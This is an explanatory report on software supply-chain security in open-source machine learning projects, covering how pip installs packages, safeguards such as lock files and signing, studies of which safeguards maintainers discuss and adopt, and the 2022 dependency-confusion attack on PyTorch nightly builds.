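# Supply-chain security in open-source machine learning projects: which safeguards maintainers use, which they neglect, and why

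## What machine learning projects depend on and how that can be attacked

An open-source machine learning project is software for building, training or running machine learning models, with source code that anyone may read, copy and change. Examples include PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used libraries for training neural networks, and many smaller tools built on them. Each project has maintainers, who can accept changes to the code and publish new versions. Some are paid for this work, and others do it in their spare time.

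A project's software supply chain is everything that goes into the program or handles it before it reaches a user: other people's packages, build tools, build servers, the registry that distributes the finished files and, in machine learning, the model files. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* defines a supply-chain attack as one that "reaches you through components you already trust". The attacker doesn't need to break into the victim's computer, because the victim installs the attacker's code along with something they wanted. A safeguard is any practice that prevents, detects or limits such an attack.

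*Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) divides the chain into five layers. The bottom layer is the runtime, which consists of Python and CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on its graphics processors. The second layer is general-purpose packages such as NumPy, which does arithmetic on arrays, and requests, which fetches data from the web. Machine learning packages (PyTorch, TensorFlow, Transformers) build on those, and finished applications such as chatbots and image generators build on the machine learning packages. The fifth layer is the services that all the others share, chiefly GitHub, where developers keep their source code, and the registry from which everyone installs packages. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) also includes the software that gathers training data and the software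 that serves finished models.

### From the install command to running code

The command `pip install torch` uses pip, Python's usual installer, to install PyTorch, whose package is named torch. According to *pip install*, by the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA), the working group that maintains pip, the command has four stages: pip reads the request, works out which packages to install, builds any that need building, and puts the files in place.

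pip downloads torch from a registry, a server that stores packages and provides them by name. The default registry is PyPI, the Python Package Index, which PyPA's *Glossary* describes as open to all Python developers. Anyone can upload a package under an unused name, so an attacker can register a misspelling of a popular name and wait for someone to install it. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, a page from an industry framework for protecting software against tampering, cites an attacker who imitated the name of Browserify, a JavaScript tool. In a variant called dependency confusion, the attacker copies the exact name of a package that a project keeps on its own server and uploads a package with that name to the public registry. The installer then fetches the attacker's package instead of the project's. This happened to PyTorch users in December 2022.

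The safeguard here is name protection, also called preventive squatting, in which a project registers names that people or installers could confuse with its own before an attacker does. CuPy, a library for array arithmetic on graphics processors, had registered 55 such names and never used most of them, according to *PEP 817* (Dekhtiar, Górny and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for changing Python's package format.

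Next pip works out the dependencies, which are the other packages that a package needs. A dependency is direct if the project itself names it, and transitive if another dependency needs it. A user who asks for one package receives all of these, including many they have never heard of. An attacker who takes over any one of them can tamper with the others, because Python does not isolate packages that run in the same program. Gao and colleagues demonstrate this with an unrelated package that changes PyTorch's value of pi to 3.

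One defence is a vetting process, a fixed procedure for examining a dependency before the project adopts or updates it. Reviewers check who maintains the dependency, what has changed since the last version, and whether the project needs it at all. Another defence is version pinning, which means naming the exact version to install. Without a pin, pip normally installs the newest compatible version, even if an attacker published it an hour ago.

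A project that only pins versions still relies on the registry to deliver the same file every time. Checking each file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, removes that reliance because any change to the file changes the hash. A lock file records the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency and the hash of each file, so the installer can refuse a file that has changed. PyPA's *pylock.toml Specification* defines a standard format for Python lock files.

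According to PyPA's *Secure installs*, pip "does not perform any checks to protect against remote tampering" unless the user asks for them. The hash PyPI supplies with each download comes from the same place as the file, so it catches a corrupted download but offers little protection against an attacker who controls the server. When a user turns on pip's own hash checking, it normally applies to every dependency, and a single one without a hash stops the installation because an attacker could use it to insert malicious code.

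A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash, and this limit matters for several of the attacks on machine learning projects. If a release was malicious from the start, a lock file made the same day pins the malicious version. A dependency cooldown is meant to address this case by making the installer ignore versions published within the last few days, in the hope that somebody else finds the problem first.

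The third stage, building, depends on the package's format. A source distribution contains source code, and installing it can run the package author's build script on the user's machine. A wheel is already built, so pip only unpacks and copies it. *PEP 665*, an earlier design for a Python lock file, accepted only wheels, partly because installing them runs no code. Users can also restrict pip to wheels, but some machine learning packages can't be installed that way. FlashAttention, a library that speeds up a central step in language models, publishes no wheels on PyPI. Dekhtiar and colleagues describe how its source distribution inspects the user's machine and downloads a suitable wheel from another server, outside pip's control.

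Refusing source distributions only postpones the danger, because the code in a wheel runs when the user imports the package. It can also run sooner, because Python executes certain startup files, including those ending in `.pth`, every time it starts. Real Python warns that a package can install such a file, which then runs even if nobody imports the package. Code isolation helps at this point by running code where it cannot reach secrets or other programs, for example in a sandbox or on a separate machine.

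Much of what pip has now installed is machine code, compiled for particular processors. Nobody can review it as they would Python code, and clean source code on GitHub doesn't prove that the wheel is clean. The user is trusting the release pipeline, the automated steps that test, build and publish a new version, usually on hosted build servers. SLSA lists a known attack for each link in the supply chain. Intruders broke into the server that held the PHP language's source code and added two malicious changes. At SolarWinds, which makes network management software, attackers got into the build platform and inserted code during each build. At Codecov, which measures how much of a program its tests cover, an attacker used leaked credentials to bypass the pipeline and upload a malicious file to the location users downloaded it from.

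A second reviewer can catch a bad change to the source, and isolation can keep one build from tampering with another. The most familiar safeguard for publishing is two-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second factor, such as a hardware key or a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. It does much less to protect a token, a stored credential that a build server uses to upload releases without a person logging in.

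Signing instead lets users check where a file came from. On PyPI, a signed statement called an attestation ties a file's hash to an identity, such as a particular GitHub build workflow. ONNX, which maintains a common format for exchanging models between libraries, signs its releases this way and publishes the command for checking them. A valid signature is evidence only of origin, so if an attacker has compromised the workflow, the malicious file will still be properly signed.

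The user then loads a model file, which holds the numbers that a neural network learned in training. This file usually comes from a model registry such as Hugging Face, so a lock file for Python packages does not cover it. An attacker could alter the numbers to make the model misbehave or, in some formats, include code that runs when the file is opened. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can infer a model's behavior by inspecting the file, and that a matching hash does not show whether the training procedure its publisher describes produced it. Formats that can hold only numbers prevent an attacker from hiding code in the file, but not from altering the numbers.

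### Who can apply which safeguard

Maintainers control only part of this chain. The registry and downstream users (anyone who installs the package, including other projects) control the rest, and most safeguards work properly only if more than one of these three acts.

| Safeguard | Maintainer | Registry | Downstream user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name protection | Registers confusable names in advance | Removes impostors, can reserve names | Checks the name and the server before installing |
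| Pinning and lock files | Pins what the project's own build servers install | Refuses to let a published file change | Installs from a lock file with hash checking on |
| Vetting and cooldowns | Examines dependencies before adopting or updating them | Removes malicious packages that someone has found | Examines packages, or waits a few days |
| Code isolation | Separates builds from secrets and from each other | Has no part in it | Runs untrusted packages and models in a sandbox |
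| Two-factor authentication | Turns it on | Can demand it of everyone who publishes | Has no part in it |
| Signing | Sets up the workflow that signs | Stores and displays the attestation | Runs the check |

PyPI does less to secure packages than users may assume. It prevents a package from changing without a new version number, according to the copy of pip's documentation that Debian distributes. But a notice on PyTorch's PyPI page describes the registry as "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them".

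Library maintainers can pin everything their build servers install, but they can hardly pin dependencies for their users. If one library requires exactly NumPy 2.1 and another requires exactly 2.2, pip cannot install the two together. Libraries therefore tend to declare a range of acceptable versions, and whoever assembles the final program has to create the lock file that protects it.

### What sets machine learning projects apart

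Most of the above holds for any Python software. The most visible difference in machine learning is package size. In version 2.15.0 of PyTorch, the wheel for an ordinary Linux machine is about 539 MB, and the release's 28 files total 9.0 GB. PyPI's *Storage Limits* sets the default at 100 MB per file and 10 GB per project across all versions, so a project like this needs an exemption. pypackaging-native's *Packaging projects with GPU code* explained in 2023 that the size comes mainly from code compiled for many generations of graphics processor. A user who distrusts the finished wheel can build PyTorch from source, but this takes 30 to 60 minutes the first time and at least 10 GB of disk space, so few people will do it for one dependency, let alone all of them.

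Besides being large, these packages are hard to distribute in the normal way because the standard labels on a wheel cannot express which version of CUDA it needs. PyTorch therefore runs its own package servers, with a different address for each type of hardware. By PyTorch's own description, its website has a panel of more than ten buttons, most of which lead to an install command with a web address in it. Other projects put the hardware in the package name. Both workarounds weaken name protection. A second server beside PyPI makes dependency confusion possible, and a user accustomed to names like `cupy-cuda12x` has little reason to doubt `numpy-cuda`, Dekhtiar and colleagues' example of a name an attacker might choose.

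Graphics processors also complicate testing. A project that supports them has to test on them, but the free build servers that open-source projects rely on usually have none, so larger projects connect their own machines. Hosted servers normally start clean for each job, but these machines may not, so code from a stranger's proposed change can alter them in ways that persist after the job ends.

Releases also come quickly. PyTorch (2026) scheduled versions 2.12, 2.13 and 2.14 eight weeks apart, on 13 May, 8 July and 2 September, and for the last of these it cut the time between freezing the code and releasing it to about three weeks. pypackaging-native explains that when PyTorch moves to a newer CUDA, packages that contain their own CUDA code break unless they have pinned the old version, and their maintainers then have to publish a new release. Maintainers in this field therefore have to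 keep updating their pins, and a long cooldown means missing versions.

Many contributors to machine learning projects trained as researchers and write code to get results. Gao and colleagues assume in their attack model that maintainers and contributors do not have strong security backgrounds. They did not measure this, but it is a reasonable assumption for software that so often begins as the code behind a paper.

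### Cost, incentive and knowledge barriers

Maintainers can leave a working safeguard unused because it takes more time or money than they have. Vetting dependencies, for example, requires someone to read the changes in every new version of each one, and that person may be a volunteer with a day job. Machine learning maintainers start with less time to spare than most. One team, which makes a tool for analyzing the movement of animals in video, told Dekhtiar and colleagues that in a couple of years it had spent hundreds of hours and over $250,000 of research funding on packaging problems alone, not counting security work.

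An incentive barrier exists when one person does the work and another benefits. For example, when a maintainer sets up signing, it protects only the users who verify the signatures.

A knowledge barrier exists when the maintainer does not know that a safeguard exists or how to use it. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a setting called `trust_remote_code`, which allows Python code supplied with a model to run when the model is loaded. Gao and colleagues report that developers often hard-code this setting as on. A developer who copied that line from an example may not know that it turns off a protection.

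These barriers look the same from the outside. For example, when a repository has no lock file, an observer cannot tell whether its maintainers had no time to add one, saw no reason to, or had never heard of lock files. Paying the maintainers would help only in the first case.

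## A count of safeguards discussed in fifty machine learning projects

One way to find out which safeguards maintainers think about is to read their discussions. In open-source projects, many of these take place on GitHub, in issues, where anyone can report a bug or request a feature, and in pull requests, where contributors propose code changes for maintainers to accept or refuse. Gao and colleagues collected 549,635 issues and pull requests from the 50 most popular repositories that GitHub listed under deep learning on 31 October 2024, and counted how many dealt with safeguards against supply-chain attacks. Very few did; the share was 1.40% in PyTorch and 0.87% in Keras, a library for building neural networks.

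### How the count worked

The safeguards came from *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022). Ladisa and colleagues read 183 scientific works, plus blog posts and incident reports, and arranged the 107 kinds of attack they found as a tree. The root is the attacker's goal of getting malicious code into a package that other people will run. The three branches are publishing a new malicious package, imitating the name of an existing one, and corrupting a real one through its source code, build or distribution. Ladisa and colleagues then matched the attacks to 33 safeguards. Martinez, one of the team, later reported 117 kinds of attack and still 33 safeguards in *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023).

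Two OpenAI language models classified the threads. GPT-3.5, the cheaper one, answered yes or no to whether each thread discussed, implemented or implied any safeguard on the list. It was instructed to answer yes whenever a thread might be relevant, so that it would miss as few as possible. For each thread that passed, GPT-4 then gave a separate answer for each safeguard, with a one-sentence reason.

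To check the results, two security researchers labelled 200 pull requests by hand. Both read 50 of these, and their agreement gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Measured against the human labels, the models had a recall of 97.8%, meaning they found nearly all the relevant threads, and a precision of 78.9%, meaning about one in five flagged threads was irrelevant.

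PyTorch shows what these errors do to the results. The models flagged 1,668 of its 119,366 threads. With a precision of 78.9%, about 1,316 of those flags were right, and if these made up 97.8% of all the relevant threads, the true number was about 1,346:

1,668 × 0.789 ÷ 0.978 ≈ 1,346, and 1,346 ÷ 119,366 ≈ 1.1%

So the corrected share is 1.1% instead of 1.4%. This assumes that the models' error rate was the same in PyTorch as in the sample, and the same in issues as in pull requests, although the researchers checked only pull requests. If the same is true of the other projects, their shares also shrink by about a fifth and the ranking stays the same.

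The recall figure is less reliable than the precision figure. The smallest whole numbers that produce both percentages are 57 flagged pull requests, 45 of them correct, and one relevant pull request that the models missed. But 200 threads drawn at random from these projects should include only a handful of flagged ones. Either the researchers scored each safeguard separately, or their sample had a much higher share of flagged threads than the full collection. In the second case, one miss in the sample could represent many in the full collection. If the other 143 pull requests were an ordinary sample of unflagged threads, one miss among them would correspond to about 820 in PyTorch, and the corrected share would be 1.8%. One thread is too few to base an estimate on, but the true share could well be above 1.4%, though it is small either way.

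### What the projects discussed

For each safeguard, Gao and colleagues counted the projects that had at least ten relevant threads. Their ranking has 20 entries, but they print only the top five and the bottom five. The table shows these ten alongside average ratings of each safeguard's utility and cost, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), which Ladisa and colleagues collected from 17 specialists in supply-chain security.

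| Safeguard | Projects with ten or more threads | Utility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | 21 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Typo detection | 19 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Dependency resolution rules | 18 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Removing unused dependencies | 14 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Reproducible builds | 11 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Secure authentication | 8 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Dedicated build service | 8 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Code isolation | 6 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
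| Vetting process | 2 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Preventive squatting | 0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

Resolution rules determine which server the installer gets a package from and which version takes priority. A build is reproducible if anyone can repeat it from the source code and get an identical file. A dedicated build service makes releases on a separate server rather than on the maintainer's own laptop.

Even version pinning was discussed in at least ten threads in fewer than half the projects, and security was seldom the reason for it. Gao and colleagues read the threads behind the most popular safeguards and found that most contributors wanted the software to work reliably, with any protection against attackers a by-product. Contributors pinned versions so that a program would keep behaving the same way, and removed unused dependencies to tidy the code.

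The motive for pinning affects how thoroughly people do it. A version number is enough to restore last month's behavior, but protecting against a tampered file also requires a hash. People who pin for convenience also have little reason to keep a pin that gets in their way.

Typo detection ranks second, but its count seems doubtful. In the taxonomy, it means guarding against misspelled package names, and it is hard to believe that 19 machine learning projects each had ten threads about that. The printed prompt lists the safeguards by name, without definitions, and this one appears as "Typo Guard / Typo Detection". The models may therefore have counted some pull requests that correct spelling mistakes in documentation, which are very common on GitHub. The published precision is an average over all safeguards, so it doesn't show how accurately the models identified this one.

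Spelling corrections might also explain why teaching projects unexpectedly take the top two places in the ranking. Microsoft's AI-For-Beginners, a course, had 13.98% of its threads flagged, and 100-Days-Of-ML-Code had 7.41%. Gao and colleagues suggest that introductory projects have few features and so concentrate on stability. But courses also consist largely of prose, so they attract people who correct it. The most heavily flagged repository in the study's comparison group was a reference guide to Linux commands.

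Among the projects ranked below the teaching projects, tools and applications built on machine learning frameworks tend to discuss safeguards more than the frameworks do. PyTorch Lightning, which organizes PyTorch training code, had a share of 4.31%, and Hugging Face's transformers library had 3.06%. TensorFlow had 1.83%, followed by PyTorch and then Keras. From a security point of view, the frameworks should discuss safeguards more than the tools do, since malicious code in PyTorch would reach everything built on it.

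The big frameworks may have a lower share of flagged threads simply because they have more threads about everything else. Gao and colleagues answer that Lightning's share is five times Keras's, even though the two projects are about the same size, with 17,225 and 18,293 threads. This is a fair reply for Keras but a weaker one for PyTorch, which had more than twice as many flagged threads as Lightning (1,668 against 743) and a low share only because it had seven times as many threads overall. It is hard to tell from these shares whether PyTorch's contributors are less aware of supply-chain security than Lightning's.

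Machine learning projects resemble other popular software in this count. The same procedure, applied to 302,033 threads from the 50 most popular repositories under GitHub's Linux topic, produced a similar distribution, with most projects at a low percentage and a few far above the rest. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, was at 2.78%, and Podman, a tool for running software in containers, was at 4.82%. The topic also includes terminal programs and a framework for writing games, so it hardly represents good security practice. Gao and colleagues argue that machine learning projects should do better than match it, because a tampered dependency can weaken a model as well as steal from its user.

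### What threads reveal about practice

These counts cover only discussion, and a maintainer can use a safeguard without discussing it. Preventive squatting is the clearest example. Registering a spare name on PyPI changes no code, so there is nothing to put in a pull request, and a maintainer who wants to keep a name from attackers has a good reason not to announce it first. Two-factor authentication is also an account setting rather than a code change, which may explain why secure authentication came up in only ten threads across eight projects, even though the experts rated it as highly as any safeguard in the table.

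The zero for squatting still suggests that the dependency confusion attack on PyTorch did not start a lively public discussion of name registration. The count ran until almost two years after the attack, and a lively discussion should have produced ten threads in PyTorch, if in no other project.

The ten-thread threshold also favours large projects. 100-Days-Of-ML-Code had only 54 threads, four of them flagged, so it could not count as discussing any safeguard, although it had the second-highest share of flagged threads. PyTorch could meet the threshold with fewer than one in ten thousand of its threads. A ranking adjusted for size might be quite different in the middle, where several safeguards are only a few projects apart.

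It is just as easy to make the opposite error of assuming that a project uses the safeguards it discusses. The models had to decide whether a thread discussed a safeguard, and a user who complains that a pinned version breaks their installation is discussing version pinning, as is a maintainer who agrees and removes the pin. Automatic update tools also add to the total because they open a pull request whenever a pinned dependency has a new version, without anyone having thought about security.

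Gao and colleagues come closer to practice by calculating the share of each project's closed security-related pull requests that maintainers had merged, meaning accepted into the code. Most projects merged between 75% and 90%. DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training very large models, merged 92.8% (90 of 97) and transformers 84.2%. PyTorch merged 64.2% (737 of 1,148) and Keras 60.0% (69 of 115). PyTorch's refusals included two proposals to drop optional dependencies, which the maintainers thought had too little value.

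The paper gives no acceptance rate for ordinary pull requests, so PyTorch's 64.2% acceptance rate for security proposals doesn't show whether its maintainers resist security work. That rate would be rather high if PyTorch merged 55% of all pull requests, but low if it merged 80%. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that closed pull requests include duplicates and ones that the contributor abandoned.

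PyTorch's figure of 64.2% may also be too low. The project often uses a bot to copy an accepted change into the main code as a new commit (a recorded change), and GitHub may then show the original pull request as closed instead of merged. PyTorch's *Add OpenSSF Scorecard Action* is one such commit. Ecosyste.ms, a service that gathers data on open-source repositories, lists an account called PyTorch MergeBot first among the project's committers, with 5,334 commits. Gao and colleagues don't explain how they identified merged pull requests. If they relied on GitHub's status alone, they counted some accepted changes as rejections. Until someone does a recount that includes the changes the bot merged, PyTorch's place near the bottom of the list is weak evidence about its maintainers.

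### Whether the neglected safeguards are the costly ones

Gao and colleagues describe the least discussed safeguards as generally the more effective ones, but the experts in the earlier survey did not rate them higher overall. They gave code isolation, vetting and preventive squatting average utility ratings of 3.9, 4.1 and 3.1, and gave the five most discussed safeguards between 3.7 and 4.3. Removing unused dependencies, one of the most routine safeguards in the table, shares the highest utility rating with secure authentication.

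Cost ratings fit the pattern much better than utility ratings do. Vetting and code isolation have the highest cost ratings, at 4.3 and 4.2, and hardly any projects discuss them. Version pinning and removing unused dependencies have the lowest and are among the most discussed. If the ten safeguards are ranked from most to least discussed and from lowest to highest cost, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.65, where 1 would mean they were identical. The corresponding figure for utility is below 0.2. The ten safeguards are a small sample from the two ends of a list, but they suggest that projects discuss low-cost safeguards more or less regardless of how useful they are.

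Two safeguards don't fit the pattern. One is reproducible builds, which scored 4.1 on cost but still reached ten threads in 11 projects. The by-product explanation may apply here, since researchers want reproducibility for its own sake. The models also may not have reliably distinguished reproducible builds from reproducible experiments.

The other exception is preventive squatting, which came last even though its cost rating of 2.9 is the same as typo detection's. Its utility rating is the lowest in the table, and two of the experts doubted that anyone could fully enforce it, partly because packages can have legitimate reasons for similar names. Maintainers who ignore it may do so because they made the same judgment, not because of cost or ignorance. But the experts were rating safeguards for open-source software as a whole, and may have undervalued this one for machine learning, where hardware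 suffixes and second package servers make names easier to confuse.

Ladisa and colleagues also surveyed 134 software developers, whose answers resemble the GitHub count. The safeguards they used most were removing unused dependencies, version pinning and automatic scanning for known vulnerabilities. About 70% knew that attackers imitate package names, but only a minority used typo detection or preventive squatting. For most of the main kinds of attack, the majority did not know whether they had any protection.

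These ratings have limits. Invitations spread through the researchers' own contacts, and only seven of the 17 experts maintained an open-source project. The developers rated only the safeguards relevant to their role, so just five people rated the ones meant specifically for maintainers. Both surveys closed in November 2021. The effort a safeguard takes can fall quickly once a registry or code host automates it, so a 2021 rating for signing releases, for example, is a poor guide to the work involved today.

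### What automated checks find in the repositories

Researchers can also measure practice more directly by examining repositories. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) makes Scorecard, a tool that runs automatic checks on a repository and scores each check from 0 to 10. The overall score is a weighted average, with weights of 10 for checks on critical risks, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022, *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*). When Scorecard cannot tell whether a project follows a practice, it leaves that check out.

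Hegewald and Beyer (2025), in *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software*, gathered OpenSSF Scorecard results for 3,248 research repositories in April 2025. The average score was 3.5, half of the 7 that OpenSSF recommends. Most of the software had passed peer review at the Journal of Open Source Software, which expects submissions to represent at least three months' work. The sample covers scientific software of every kind, so the results apply to machine learning only by analogy, though the analogy is reasonable for projects that began as code for a paper.

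The checks differed enormously. Almost every repository avoided dangerous patterns in its build workflows (an average of 9.87) and kept compiled files out of its source code (9.59). These are safeguards that a project gets by doing nothing unusual. Where maintainers had to set something up, they mostly hadn't:

- Only 14% of the repositories had a release for Scorecard to examine, and 97.4% of those scored 0 for signing.
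- Among repositories with automated workflows to assess, 96.9% failed to limit the workflows' credentials to the permissions they needed.
- Nearly 70% scored 0 for branch protection, the GitHub settings that stop people from overwriting the main code or changing it without review.
- An automatic tool for updating dependencies was present in 14.5% of the repositories that Scorecard could assess.

Cost alone can't explain why maintainers skip branch protection. The experts in Ladisa and colleagues' survey gave it the lowest average cost of any safeguard, 2.0, and a utility of 4.2. Hegewald and Beyer suggest a lack of awareness, knowledge or resources, but call these causes speculative until somebody surveys the developers. In their conclusion, they go further and take the results to point to a lack of knowledge. Inactivity may also be a reason, since few people will configure review rules for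 a project they have finished with. Of the repositories, 63.5% scored 0 for maintenance, which means that they were inactive or archived.

Pinning was the most discussed safeguard in Gao and colleagues' count and among the most used in the developer survey, yet the research repositories averaged 0.11 out of 10 for it. This is mostly because Scorecard defines pinning more strictly than most people do. It checks what a project's build scripts and workflows install, and requires a hash that identifies the exact file. Most people would consider `numpy==2.1.0` pinned, but it receives no credit because it specifies only the version. The low score is therefore compatible with widespread version pinning.

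Published Scorecard results for machine learning projects range widely. TensorFlow scored 7.3 in May (OpenSSF, 2026), and ONNX scored 8.7 in September (OpenSSF, 2026). The older results below are copies from Ecosyste.ms. The last column repeats the share of threads that Gao and colleagues' models flagged, where their paper reports one.

| Project | Scorecard | Date | Source | Flagged threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
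| ONNX | 8.7 | September 2026 | OpenSSF | – |
| TensorFlow | 7.3 | May 2026 | OpenSSF | 1.83% |
| huggingface_hub (downloads models) | 6.2 | August 2025 | Ecosyste.ms | – |
| PyTorch Lightning | 5.1 | August 2025 | Ecosyste.ms | 4.31% |
| Ignite (PyTorch training tools) | 4.7 | August 2025 | Ecosyste.ms | – |
| transformers | 4.4 | August 2025 | Ecosyste.ms | 3.06% |
| TorchRec (PyTorch recommendation systems) | 4.4 | August 2025 | Ecosyste.ms | – |

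All seven score above the research average, as one would hope for projects backed by companies or large communities. Among the three with both figures, TensorFlow had the smallest share of flagged threads and the best score. Three projects are too few to prove anything, and the dates differ, but the example casts doubt on using discussion as a proxy for security.

The scores on individual checks are more informative than the totals because they show that a project can review changes carefully and still have a careless release pipeline. The transformers repository scored 9 for code review because reviewers had approved 27 of its last 30 changes. It scored 0 for pinning. It also scored 0 for workflow permissions, because most of its workflows set no overall limit on what their credentials could do. Its third 0 was for dangerous workflows, a check that 98.7% of the research repositories passed,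 because one workflow used text from a commit message in a way that could let an attacker run commands.

TensorFlow's results are nearly the reverse. It scored 9 for workflow permissions and had pinned 27 of the 28 ready-made GitHub actions in its workflows. But only 2 of the 121 pip commands in its build files used hashes, and its overall score for pinning was 1. Some of those commands are in files for Ubuntu 16.04, an old operating system that probably nobody still builds with. TensorFlow scored 0 for code review because Scorecard found approvals for only 2 of 30 changes. Many reviews probably happen elsewhere, since Google's engineers do much of their TensorFlow work in the company's internal system and export the result to GitHub, the only place Scorecard checks.

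Missing evidence can also raise a project's score. Scorecard found no TensorFlow releases on GitHub to check for signatures, so it left signing out of the average. If it had entered a 0, the overall score would have been 6.7, below the recommended threshold, instead of 7.3. Scorecard also does not detect two-factor authentication. None of its standard checks covers preventive squatting or a vetting process, the two safeguards at the bottom of Gao and colleagues' ranking, so it cannot confirm or contradict those two results.

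It is also unclear whether a high score makes software safer. Zahan and colleagues used Scorecard results for packages on PyPI and npm, the JavaScript registry, to predict how many vulnerabilities people had reported in each package. The individual practices explained only 9% to 12% of the variation, and packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities. The most likely reason is that well-run, popular projects attract people who look for flaws and report them. In addition, most vulnerabilities are accidental bugs, so counting them is a poor way to measure whether a project could stop an attacker from tampering with a release.

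Scores vary with who maintains the software. In *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security*, Kalu, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2026) ran Scorecard on 5,937 research repositories and grouped them by type of maintainer. The median score was 2.7 for individuals, 2.8 for institutions such as universities, 3.1 for research groups and 3.6 for communities and foundations. For comparison, the median was 3.9 for repositories of the Apache Software Foundation, which has corporate backing and established rules for running projects.

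A foundation can supply both time and know-how, so a lack of either could explain this ordering equally well. Gaps in the data may also contribute, because Scorecard could not evaluate 28% of the checks in a typical individual's repository, compared with 11% in a typical community's. Even Apache's typical repository scores 3.9, so a threshold of 7 is demanding, which makes TensorFlow's and ONNX's results look better and the research average look a little less poor.

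## Protecting package names after the 2022 attack on PyTorch

PyTorch publishes nightly builds from its newest code for people who want to try features before a release. In late 2022, its Linux nightly builds needed a package named torchtriton, which contained Triton, a language and compiler for deep learning operations. PyTorch kept torchtriton on its own package server and had not registered the name on PyPI, so an attacker was able to register it there. According to PyTorch's notice about the attack, people who installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December received the attacker's package instead of PyTorch's.

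The malicious copy of Triton included a program that read SSH keys, environment variables (where developers often keep passwords) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them to an outside server. The program ran only when code imported Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. The attack did not affect PyTorch's stable releases.

PyTorch heard about the package at around 16:40 GMT on 30 December, after five days in which nobody had reported it. The change removing the dependency went into the code about six hours later, at 22:49, according to a user in the forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*. The uploader had described the package on PyPI as a test for dependency confusion. Wiz's *pytorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), an entry in a security company's incident database, records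 the uploader's later statement that there was no malicious intent and that the data was gone. Nobody outside could check this, so it was sensible for anyone affected to replace their keys.

### How pip came to install the wrong package

The dependency confusion took four steps:

1. The user gave pip the address of PyTorch's server in addition to PyPI, because the nightly builds were not on PyPI.
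2. pip downloaded the nightly build and read its list of dependencies. Such a list gives names and versions, but not the server each package should come from.
3. pip looked for torchtriton on both servers and found a package on each.
4. pip installed the one from PyPI.

PyTorch explained the last step by saying that PyPI "takes precedence". pip's rule is slightly different. It pools the versions of a package from all servers, without preferring any server, and normally installs the highest compatible version. An attacker can often get a malicious package installed by giving it a large version number.

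Two-factor authentication would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker never logged in to a PyTorch account. A lock file with hashes would have blocked the malicious package, but people who install nightly builds want a new build every few days and probably seldom keep a lock file.

### What PyTorch changed

PyTorch withdrew every nightly build that needed torchtriton and renamed the dependency pytorch-triton. It also registered a dummy package under the new name on PyPI, a practice known as preventive squatting, and asked PyPI's administrators for ownership of the old name. A participant in the forum thread called such placeholders the common approach and said that NVIDIA uses them for its CUDA packages. One NVIDIA placeholder on PyPI displays a warning that the user has the wrong package, with instructions for installing the right one from NVIDIA's server.

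The only version of the pytorch-triton placeholder is more than three years old, but it was still downloaded 650 times in a month, according to code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*, a French government copy of package statistics. Mirrors and security scanners probably account for some of these downloads. The rest are installations that would have fetched an attacker's code if an attacker had owned the name.

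A placeholder of this kind makes installation fail on purpose, which causes work for other projects but is much less harmful than stolen keys. In January 2026, tdophung (2026) removed pytorch-triton from the requirements of Transformer Engine, NVIDIA's library for speeding up language models, because pip could fetch the placeholder from PyPI. Transformer Engine now assumes that users already have the real package from their PyTorch installation.

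The fix protected only one package name. An attacker could exploit the name of any other package that is on PyTorch's server but not on PyPI in the same way. A forum user asked whether PyTorch's release pipeline would now check for such names, and the person who replied did not know. The check would be a simple matter of listing the packages on the server and looking up each one on PyPI.

Starting with version 2.3, PyTorch took a safer approach for its stable releases by using the triton package from PyPI, which contains the real compiler. Red Hat's *Torch downstream build does not depend on Triton* shows that torch 2.7.1 required exactly triton 3.3.1 on Linux, whether torch came from PyPI or from PyTorch's server. Because the name is already taken, a stranger can't register it. An attacker would have to take over the Triton project's account or its release pipeline.

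### Why the separate servers remain

Dependency confusion needs at least two servers, so PyTorch could end it by putting everything on PyPI, but PyPI's size limits and the lack of GPU labels on wheels prevent this. Talk Python's *Wheel Next + Packaging PEPs* (2026) notes that even for CPUs, pip downloads wheels built for the processor features of 2009, because it cannot select wheels built for newer ones. PyTorch therefore publishes to both PyPI and download.pytorch.org, as it did with version 2.9.1.

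Moving even one dependency to PyPI can exceed the default file-size limit. A single wheel of triton 3.9.0, for one version of Python and one type of processor, is 263 MB, more than two and a half times the maximum. A project that needs more room has to ask PyPI's support staff, who also handle account recovery and name disputes. In *PEP 755*, a draft policy for PyPI, Lev (2024) acknowledged that understaffing had delayed all three kinds of requests.

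A change to the wheel format could remove the labelling problem. *PEP 825* (Dekhtiar, Górny and colleagues, 2026) proposes variant wheels, which would let builds for different hardware share one name on one server, with the installer choosing among them. Employees of Meta and of Astral, which makes the installer uv, helped write the proposal. The installer would rely on extra components, called variant providers, to detect the machine's hardware. Users would have to trust these components too, and EuroPython's *Packaging Summit* in July 2026 scheduled a session on whether they can.

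### Look-alike, abandoned and invented names

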